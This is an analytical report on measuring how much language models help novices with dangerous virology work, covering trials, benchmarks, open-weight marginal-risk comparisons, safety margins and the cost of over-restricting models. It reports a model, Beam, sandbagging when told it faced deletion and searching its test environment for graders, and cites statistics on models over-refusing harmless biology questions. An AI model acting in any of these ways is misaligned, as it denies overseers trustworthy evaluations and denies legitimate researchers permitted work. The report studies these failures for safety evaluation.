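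How fast uplift grows also depends on what held the novices back. If they lacked manual skill, better advice will change little, but if the advice was wrong, uplift could rise quickly as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues examined this for the cloning task, which includes a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But according to the laboratory notebooks, many had also ordered wrong ones, and only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

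If a newer model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan with the help of weaker models may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, progress on one computational step could make a large difference to a laboratory result. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written questions than 2026 models do, which matters especially for novices.

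The users will change as well. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in using language models. People who have used them daily for another year or two may get more out of the same model.

### A repeated trial in software development

METR has run a second trial in software development with newer AI tools. These trials are relevant to dangerous capabilities because AI that makes programmers faster may also speed up AI research.

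*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced the time by 20%.

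The developers worked with tools from February to June 2025, and METR published the result in July. The delay was much shorter than in biology, but the result was still soon out of date. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it did not rule out future models speeding up developers in the same setting.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

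| Trial and participants | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the follow-up are null, since their intervals include zero change. But the estimate for the returning developers differs from the first trial's estimate by more than chance would easily produce. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02. Someone who read only the follow-up could miss that the effect had probably changed. The calculation can't show that better tools caused the difference, because six of the original developers did not return and METR had also changed the pay.

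METR considers the estimates from its follow-up unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. They expected AI to help most on these tasks, so leaving them out probably made the measured speedup too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged participation. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once and did something else while they waited, so the hours they reported were no longer a good measure of the work a task required.

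METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states more confidently that the new data suggest more recent models "cause material acceleration". This conclusion is based less on the randomised comparison than on conversations with developers and the likely direction of the bias.

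The newer tools had thus made the trial's first result outdated and its method unreliable. METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would lower the trial's statistical power and might discourage even more people from joining.

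Biology trials have not reached this point, but they could. Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, members of the internet group became more convinced that language models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced. If people become less willing to spend two months without AI, more of them will refuse to take part or use it secretly. A later trial could then find little uplift from a model that gives a lot.

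### Why a trial does not fit a release schedule

Suppose that when training ends, a company has a laboratory, approved tasks and 150 recruits ready, and plans to launch the model three weeks later. Eight weeks of sessions would still delay the launch by five weeks, even if the analysis took no time. METR is sympathetic to the view that a trial for every release is infeasible, and would prefer regular trials that cover several models together.

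A developer can fit a human trial into its schedule if it leaves out the laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial that the company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. A small number of participants wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using a pre-launch version of Beam and others using Kimi K3, a competitor's model. Unlike any published laboratory trial, this one tested a model that was about to be released. It could not show whether the plans would work in practice or whether a novice could carry them out. It also compared Beam only with another AI model, and Beam's advantage over that model may be much smaller than its advantage over the internet.

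By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of a 2026 model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two studies of novices published that year in its table of human studies. One is the Active Site trial. In the other, 57 participants worked only on computers, with models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Both studies measured uplift from models of roughly the same generation, which were a year or more old when Reflection published its report. In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues still cite the Active Site trial as evidence on novices in the laboratory.

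Newer tests measure different things. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. It covers current models, including GPT-6 Astra, but does not measure what novices can do with them. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. If those trials take as long as Active Site's did, their results will also describe models that developers have already replaced.

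### What an old result can still support

The internet group's success rate remains useful because it does not depend on any model. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed without a model's help. With a baseline of 6.6%, a later finding that models add 15 percentage points would mean that they more than triple the success rate. Without a known baseline, the same 15 points could be a small relative gain or a very large one. The baseline will also age as online material improves, but probably more slowly than the model group's results.

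Later researchers can also reuse the method, including its task definitions and blind assessment procedures. Active Site calls its trial a "snapshot" and says it is committed to repeating it.

The upper limit on uplift still applies to the models and novices that Active Site tested. It is weaker evidence about the same models today, because users and tools may have improved. The trial gives no upper limit for newer models.

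A finding of danger would have stayed relevant for longer. If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices make a virus, a developer would have had good reason to expect at least as much help from a stronger model without safeguards. A null result doesn't support a similar inference about newer models, because a harmless model can have a dangerous successor. A developer that cites the null result for a 2026 model therefore has to explain why the newer model would not help novices more. That is difficult because Rodriguez and colleagues have found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

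## Estimating uplift for a model no trial has tested

To apply the Active Site result to a new model, a developer has to estimate how much more that model would help novices than the models of mid-2025 did. The developer can run tests on a computer, ask the new model questions from the old trial, compare it with a model already on the market, study experts instead of novices, or extrapolate from past progress. These methods are all much faster than a laboratory trial, but nobody has been able to check any of them against a second trial of the same kind.

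### Proxy tests

A proxy test is a cheap, fast test, such as a benchmark, used in place of a slow human trial. The developer runs it on the new model, or on people using the model, and infers from the score what novices would achieve in a laboratory. That inference is difficult because two studies of the same generation of models reached very different results.

One is the Active Site trial. The other is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer. Ten participants without scientific training took written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

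After statistical adjustment, novices with models got over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as an odds ratio interval, and 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too, since 17% is only about three and a half times 5%. Results varied by task.

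| Task | Internet only | With language models | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Designing pieces of DNA on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

On the first two tests, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet (22.2% and 31.0%).

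Both studies gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI does not explain why only one study found a clear effect. Chance is not a good explanation either, because a rough comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.02, although their intervals just overlap. As an odds ratio, the Active Site interval for the core tasks runs from 0.2 to about 3.0, and its upper end just reaches the interval from Zhang and colleagues.

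The more likely reason is that written tests require only a right answer, while laboratory work also requires the skill to act on it. Suppose half of the novices with only the internet find a workable plan within eight weeks, and one in ten of those can carry it out, for a success rate of 5%. If a model quadruples the odds of finding a workable plan, the share who find one rises from 50% to 80%, but the success rate rises only from 5% to 8%. The Active Site trial would probably have missed a difference of that size, so a large effect on written tests is compatible with its null result.

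The long virology task may suggest the same thing. The researchers gave everyone the key published paper, so participants had less to look up, and the models' advantage disappeared. But this is weak evidence, because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

The study also drew its written answers from only ten people. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

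### Calibrating a benchmark against trials

To convert a benchmark score into an estimate of laboratory uplift, researchers need to know how uplift changes as the score rises. This requires several laboratory trials with the same tasks and similar participants, but with models that have clearly different scores. Researchers could then plot the uplift in each trial against the score of its models, fit a line to the points and use it to estimate the uplift from an untested model. They would need at least three trials to check whether the line predicts anything, because a line can be drawn through any two points. Medical researchers similarly check whether a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, can stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as strokes.

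Only one large trial has been run so far, so calibration rests on one data point. A second trial might add less than hoped. Suppose Active Site repeated its trial with models that score ten points higher and again saw only a handful of successes. The 95% interval for the change in uplift would run from about one-fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate, so even an estimate of no change would be compatible with uplift five times as high. If the researchers pooled all five tasks, as they did in their Bayesian analysis, the factor would be roughly 2.4 instead of five. Finding laboratory endpoints that many people reach is therefore more urgent for calibration than writing better benchmarks.

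The scores also have to be comparable, and published scores may not be. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52.0% on its Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score it had recorded for any model. Hindustan Times gives 55% to 61% for the latest models. The higher figures may come from later models, different prompts or another version of the test. Reflection, for example, used 107 text-only questions from a revised version when it tested Beam. The best model of early 2025 scored 43.8%, so the gain over the following year was about eight points using SecureBio's figure and 11 to 17 points using Hindustan Times's. A developer could get very different estimates of uplift from the same calibration line, depending on which figure it used.

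An average score can also hide which tasks models have improved on. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Averaging over all questions would dilute those gains, so a developer should calibrate with the harder tasks.

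If a new model scores no higher than the models in a trial on a broad set of benchmarks, including hard ones, its developer can reasonably apply the trial's upper limit on uplift to it. The developer does not need to calibrate the benchmarks, because it is not extrapolating. This works for many of the small, cheap models that companies release, but not for the most capable ones, where the decision is hardest.

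### When scores understate what a model can do

A proxy test is only useful if the score reflects what a determined user could get out of the model, and refusals are the most visible problem. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, but the model itself still partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task about evading DNA suppliers' safety checks. Older models refused much more on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where Claude Opus 4 declined over 90% of questions and GPT-5.4 declined 35%.

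The raw score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although someone who gets around the refusal may receive a correct one. SecureBio therefore calculates a corrected score as well, using only the questions the model answered. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the remaining 65 correctly. Its raw score is 45% and its corrected score is 69%. The model might have got all of the refused questions right or none, so its true ability could be anywhere from 45% to 80%. If it refuses 90 questions, the test provides almost no information about its ability.

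Refusal counts are imprecise. The pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then solved part or all of it anyway, describing this as a safer alternative. On some tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it did not refuse.

A model's score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. On the task about DNA suppliers' checks, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam an average score of 27.9%, eleventh among 13 models. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts, Beam scored 51.6% and ranked fifth. The average applies to an attacker who asks once, and one who asks three times can get the higher score only if he can tell which answer is best. An expert is much more likely to be able to do that than a novice.

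Even a cooperative model may help people less than it could. The best model in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 49% alone on a molecular biology test, but novices who had models to help them scored 25%. On the LAB-Bench questions, the figures were 61% and 42%. Safeguards do not seem to have caused the gap, as almost 90% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Participants who deferred more to the models' answers tended to score higher, so some of the gap probably came from people overruling good advice. As users learn when to trust a model, its uplift can rise without any change to the model. Deferring more does not always help, though, because in the Active Site trial the models' confident advice was often wrong.

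The most troubling possibility is that a model recognises a test and performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Reflection tried to provoke this by telling Beam that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, and a second AI system detected the resulting wrong answers with high accuracy. This result is useful, but it involved sandbagging that the researchers had induced and knew to look for. A model that underperformed without prompting and left no trace in its output would look weak. Reflection also saw Beam search its test environment for files that might contain graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, but it evidently treated at least some of the tasks as tests.

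A developer can reduce most of these problems by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, allowing several attempts, and giving the model good tools. Even then, the score will be somewhat too low, so it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Replaying the old trial with a new model

The Active Site trial produced transcripts of what participants asked their models and notebooks recording what they did next. Researchers can ask a newer model such questions and check whether its advice would have been right, which requires no laboratory or new participants. This shows which of the old models' mistakes the newer one still makes.

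Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND used these records to recount how many people in the cloning task had a workable plan. They found 29, instead of the 56 that the original analysis implied. Of the other 31 people who had requested materials, 27 had used a wrong combination of materials and four had used the right materials with the wrong method.

The number of people who had a workable plan affects how much we should expect better models to help. If all 56 people who requested materials had one and only 12 succeeded, the main obstacle was manual skill, and better advice could hardly have helped. If only 29 had one, about half of the 56 failed before their manual skill mattered. Newer models no longer make several of the old mistakes, so they could help those people.

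The previous section estimated that 32% of the model group would have succeeded at cloning if all 60 had had a workable plan. That estimate assumes that 41% of people with such a plan succeed at the bench. The 41% figure is based on only 29 people and has a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%, so the success rate at cloning with a newer model could be anywhere from 20% to 46%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the results are consistent with anything from almost no uplift in cloning to a success rate two and a half times the internet group's.

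More transcripts would narrow this range but would not remove replay's other limits. If a new model answers the first question differently, the participant would probably have asked something else next, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. Replay also cannot show whether she would have believed the better advice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the novices with access to models expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers.

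Above all, replay cannot show whether people would succeed at hands-on laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues chose a step that was purely computational and easy to check, and on which they expected language models to do well. Improvement on that step is weak evidence about whether people would get better at keeping cells alive or noticing contamination.

Replay is therefore better at casting doubt on an old null result than at estimating the new model's uplift. If the new model repeats the mistakes that stopped people in 2025, its developer has some reason to think the old result still applies. If the model no longer makes those mistakes, one explanation for the null result no longer applies, but the developer still doesn't know how much uplift the model provides.

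### Comparison with a model that is already available

Some developers ask the narrower question of whether a new model would add to the danger from models anyone can already use. This added danger is called marginal risk. Reflection relied on marginal risk when it published Beam's weights in November 2026. Its safety framework rates a model as "Limited" if it neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands threats relative to comparable open-weight models.

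For biology, Reflection's evidence included the planning study that used Kimi K3 as a comparison. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write their plans, using only the model assigned to them, whose identity was hidden behind an alias. An expert then scored the plans on 14 criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
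| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection states that the study is not statistically significant and treats it as one input among several, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The study cannot support that conclusion. It had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift. It also had too few participants to estimate success rates precisely. One of the ten people with Kimi K3 produced a substantial plan, but with a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 45%. The comparison between the models was just as imprecise. If one model enabled 10% of users to write a good plan and the other 40%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time.

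Reflection's rating therefore depends mainly on Beam's benchmark results and on the availability of similar models. Beam came eighth of 13 open-weight models on general molecular biology and eleventh on both DNA design tasks, but tied for third on virology and came first on human pathogens. Reflection judged that these capabilities are within the range of existing models and that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is immaterial.

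A good argument for this reasoning is that if an equally helpful model is free to download, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users of it. Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in one test, the second-highest rate among the models tested, although people who have a model's weights can train refusals away.

The argument still depends on the existing model's level of danger being acceptable. Beam would pass the comparison even if Kimi K3 was too dangerous to release. The comparison also doesn't account for people using models together. Zhang and colleagues let participants check one model's answers against another's, and two equally good models that make different mistakes may help a novice more than either does alone.

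#### Biocreep

The comparison becomes less reliable when developers repeat it. Clinical trialists call this biocreep. A company shows that a new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one, and the new drug becomes the standard. The next company then compares its drug with that one. Every drug passes its trial, but after several rounds the latest may be hardly better than a placebo.

With dangerous capabilities, the drift is upward. Suppose developers regard 20% more uplift than the last model as immaterial, and every release adds the full 20%. Uplift doubles after four releases and is more than four times the original level after eight, although no developer ever found a material difference. Small studies miss most differences, so they allow larger increases. Developers can also choose which model to compare theirs with, and choosing the most dangerous one available makes their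 own easier to approve.

Trialists limit biocreep by comparing new drugs with a placebo where that is ethical, or with an older drug whose benefit is well established. AI developers could include a group with only the internet, or keep comparing new models with the same old one. Open-weight models suit this because their weights stay the same and every developer can get them. A developer would then report the increase over today's best available model, which shows how much withholding the new one would achieve, and the increase over the fixed reference, which shows how much more dangerous the available models have become. A regulator could set a limit on the second figure.

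### Studies with experts

Experts may benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If so, a study with experts would give earlier warning than a novice trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a planning study with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI access earned 64% of the available points on average, against 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but evaluators considered none of the plans fully viable. In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4.5 raised experts' scores on a written virus reconstruction task by a factor of 1.97.

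The older evidence is weaker but also suggests that models help experienced people more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 written trial, biologists with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though neither gain was statistically significant. SecureBio's specialists talked with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours and found that the models often withheld practical details but gave good high-level direction. The lack of detail probably limits how much the models help novices, but the direction may still be useful to experienced people.

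However, experts do not always gain first. A specialist already knows much of what a model could tell her, so she has less to gain on some tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the novices started far below the experts on the virology test and finished above them. Finding no uplift for experts therefore does not rule out uplift for novices.

A finding of expert uplift also does not settle how dangerous a model is. Novices vastly outnumber virologists, so they probably include more people with bad intentions, but each virologist is much more likely to succeed. A developer has to decide which group it is more worried about, and a threshold written for novices does not cover experts.

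Experts differ greatly in skill, so comparisons between small groups of them are imprecise. Researchers can avoid this problem by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order, and comparing each expert's two results. The two tasks must be about equally hard, and what an expert learns from the first must not help much with the second. This design is feasible when the task is to write a plan. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any design that tests experts on laboratory work.

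### Extrapolation and safety margins

A developer can also predict uplift from the trend in benchmark scores. Scores tend to rise fairly regularly with the computing power used in training, so a developer can estimate a large model's scores from those of smaller models before training ends. This may leave enough time to prepare a trial. But predicting uplift from an estimated score has all the problems of calibration, and a steady rise in the average score can hide a sudden improvement on the one step that held people back.

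Expert judgement is an alternative to a fitted trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the Active Site result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The forecast for the model group was far too high. Only 5.2% of that group completed the tasks, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 13%. The two forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which, like the planners' assumption, is within the trial's interval. The forecasters may therefore have been right about the relative effect but underestimated how hard the tasks were.

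Experience with AI research suggests that old findings about what models cannot do deserve little trust. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 22 of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 17 had weakened. The claims that did not hold up were mostly about failures that newer models have stopped making, such as inventing references. Claims about preferences and judgement held up better. A null result on uplift is partly a claim that models fail to help, so it resembles the claims that did not hold up. Queen and Zou did not measure uplift, so their figures are a reason to doubt an old null result but cannot replace an estimate for the untested model.

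A safety margin is a way to make allowance for all this. (It is different from the margin that a trial has to exclude.) The developer starts from the old trial's upper limit, multiplies it by an allowance for progress since then and by another for weak elicitation, and checks whether the product is still below the uplift it considers dangerous:

upper limit × progress × elicitation < dangerous uplift

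With the Active Site limit of 2.62 and a dangerous uplift of five, the two allowances multiplied together can't exceed about 1.9. If the developer considers a doubling dangerous, 2.62 is already above the threshold before either allowance is applied.

The replay gives a rough idea of how much margin a developer needs. If the 32% estimate is right, a 2026 model would double the model group's success rate at cloning. If the same share as before of those who succeeded at cloning also completed the other core tasks, twice as many people would complete all three. The upper limit would rise from 2.62 to about 5.2, which is above five even before any allowance for elicitation.

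This means that a developer can no longer use the 2025 trial to rule out a fivefold uplift unless it can show that its model would have improved the cloning results by less than the calculation assumes. The calculation does not show that 2026 models give a fivefold uplift. It combines a pessimistic limit with an estimate of progress that is probably too high, and the true figure may well be below two.

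## The costs of false reassurance and of over-restriction

On the existing evidence, a 2026 model might give novices almost no help or might multiply their success several times over. Its developer can still make a reasonable decision without knowing whether the model is dangerous, by judging whether danger is likely enough to justify a restriction. That judgment depends on how much harm would result from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted and from restricting a safe one.

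### When a restriction is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift. Let H be the harm people would do in a year with a dangerous model released without restrictions. A restriction prevents a share r of that harm. It costs C a year whether or not the model is dangerous, counting both the developer's lost revenue and what legitimate users lose.

If the developer releases the model freely, the expected loss is p × H. If it restricts the model, the expected loss is C plus the harm that gets through anyway, p × (1 − r) × H. Restriction is better when

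C + p × (1 − r) × H < p × H

which simplifies to

p × r × H > C, or p > C/(rH)

The developer should therefore restrict the model when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost, which is when the probability of danger is above C/(rH).

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of harm a year, and that safeguards would prevent half of it at a cost of $1 billion a year. That is the cost of 200,000 biologists each losing 100 hours a year, at $50 an hour. The safeguards are worth their cost if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%, which is $1 billion divided by the $50 billion of harm they would prevent. A developer who puts the probability at 10% would expect to prevent $5 billion of harm for $1 billion.

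The table shows how the answer changes with each input. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Harm (H) | Share prevented (r) | Cost (C) | Restrict if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 2% |
| Restriction also delays medicines | $100 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 20% |
| Attackers can easily switch to another model | $100 billion | 5% | $1 billion | 20% |
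| Smaller harm | $10 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 20% |
| Larger harm | $1,000 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Medicines delayed and attackers can switch | $100 billion | 5% | $10 billion | 200% (never) |

An error in estimating the cost of restriction matters as much as an equally large error in estimating the harm. In the last row, restriction would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain that the model was dangerous, so the developer would need a better or lower-cost safeguard rather than more evidence about uplift.

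A null result does not give the developer a value for p, but it should change the value the developer had before. Suppose a developer thought there was a 20% chance that its model doubled novices' odds of success and an 80% chance that it gave no uplift. A trial with the power of Active Site's would miss a doubling 64% of the time. If there were no uplift, it would find no significant uplift 97.5% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is

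0.2 × 0.64 / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.975) = 14%

The null result is mildly reassuring, but 14% is still far above the 2% in the starting example.

### From uplift to harm

The $100 billion in the example is close to a published estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti multiplied the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus and avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the deaths an epidemic would cause.

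Righetti then considered an AI that passed two tests. It would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in three months by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%, and help them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He valued each life at about $8.75 million, which puts the additional 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion a year.

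A rough recalculation with Righetti's central values suggests that almost half of this increase in risk comes from more people attempting attacks, rather than from attackers becoming more skilled. He assumed that more people would try if they knew AI made success likelier. His death tolls are also medians, whereas the rule requires averages. The averages are higher because a few very large epidemics would account for many of the expected deaths. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities like this, the average is about four times the median.

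The Forecasting Research Institute connected the question of harm directly to the Active Site trial. Before the results were known, it asked its three groups of forecasters how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
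| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, but their group had only 17 people, and the institute warns that the differences between groups are noisy.

The institute also asked about the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

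This is a modest change for people who had mostly expected models to help a great deal. But novices' laboratory skills are only one part of the risk, which also includes accidents and attacks by people who are already skilled.

The forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded in a repeat of the trial, and 0.3% if only 5% of the model group succeeded. This is the judgement, mentioned earlier, that a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak. The forecasters did not expect the model group to reach 25% soon. Their median forecast for its success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

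Their answers also allow a rough estimate for smaller uplifts. If a fivefold uplift multiplied only the risk from novices, the answers imply that novices account for about a third of the total risk. Doubling novices' success would then raise the total from 0.3% to 0.4%. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a fivefold uplift would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, close to his own estimate. A doubling would add 2,500, equivalent to about $22 billion. With the other inputs from the starting example, the developer should restrict a model if the probability that it doubles novices' success is above about 9%.

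These figures depend on forecasts of the effects of an event that has not happened, and such forecasts have a poor record here. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, years before most participants expected. The institute's later panel nevertheless put the risk at 0.3%, not 1.5%. The panels were different, which may explain some of the gap, but nobody has yet been able to test the opinion that a fivefold uplift would double the risk.

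### How much harm a safeguard prevents

The 2025 survey also gives an estimate of r. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. By these estimates, the measures would remove about 89% of the increase over the baseline. However, no single developer could introduce them, because they require every frontier model to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), and companies that sell synthetic DNA in the major economies to screen their customers and orders.

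A developer acting alone prevents much less harm if attackers can use other models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biological questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them, but someone it refused could take the same questions to DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused only 5.6%. The highest refusal rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for one of OpenAI's.

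The study recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or useful. A safeguard on a new model can therefore still prevent a lot of harm if the model is much more capable than its poorly protected rivals. If the model is only slightly more capable, r may be close to the 5% in the table.

### What over-restriction costs

Claude Fable 5 is a clear recent case of a developer choosing to restrict too much. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier passed these queries to a less capable model, so users usually got a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

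In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about health and education. But questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

A small test published on seconds0.pages.dev gives an idea of the original false-positive rate. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, all from the 60 on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology. It blocked every high-school biology question but only 11 of 15 on virology. The page is anonymous and the samples are small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the pattern fits Anthropic's account.

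Marshall and colleagues also asked 52 models 144 simple, harmless questions that models should always answer. Most models answered more than 98% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These two mainly refused questions about sensitive subjects, such as biosafety, rather than questions about biology in general.

Refusals are much more common when AI agents do real research tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* (2026) reports that 16 combinations of models and software refused between 7% and 74% of 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research. They refused between 1% and 62% of 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones. The agents probably reacted to wording, because legitimate tasks often contained words such as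 "pathogen", while the test's designers deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. The safeguards would look better against careless attackers, but a careful attacker would avoid those words too.

A refusal rate alone can be misleading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) argues that it ranks models wrongly, and uses 47 sets of three prompts that vary only the biological risk while keeping the type of task the same. A developer needs to know both how many dangerous requests its safeguards stop and how many harmless ones they stop.

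Even when a classifier is accurate, most of the requests it stops are harmless, because attackers are so rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a classifier flags 90% of those requests and 1% of all others. It will flag about 1,100 harmless requests for every harmful one.

#### What working scientists lose

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a researcher asked several models a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert colleague graded the other answers, giving 85% to the best two, which came from open-weight models, and 75% to the older Claude Opus 5. The refusal did these researchers very little harm because they had good alternatives, but an attacker with the same question would have had them too. When good alternatives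 exist, both C and r are lower, and the developer has to judge which falls more.

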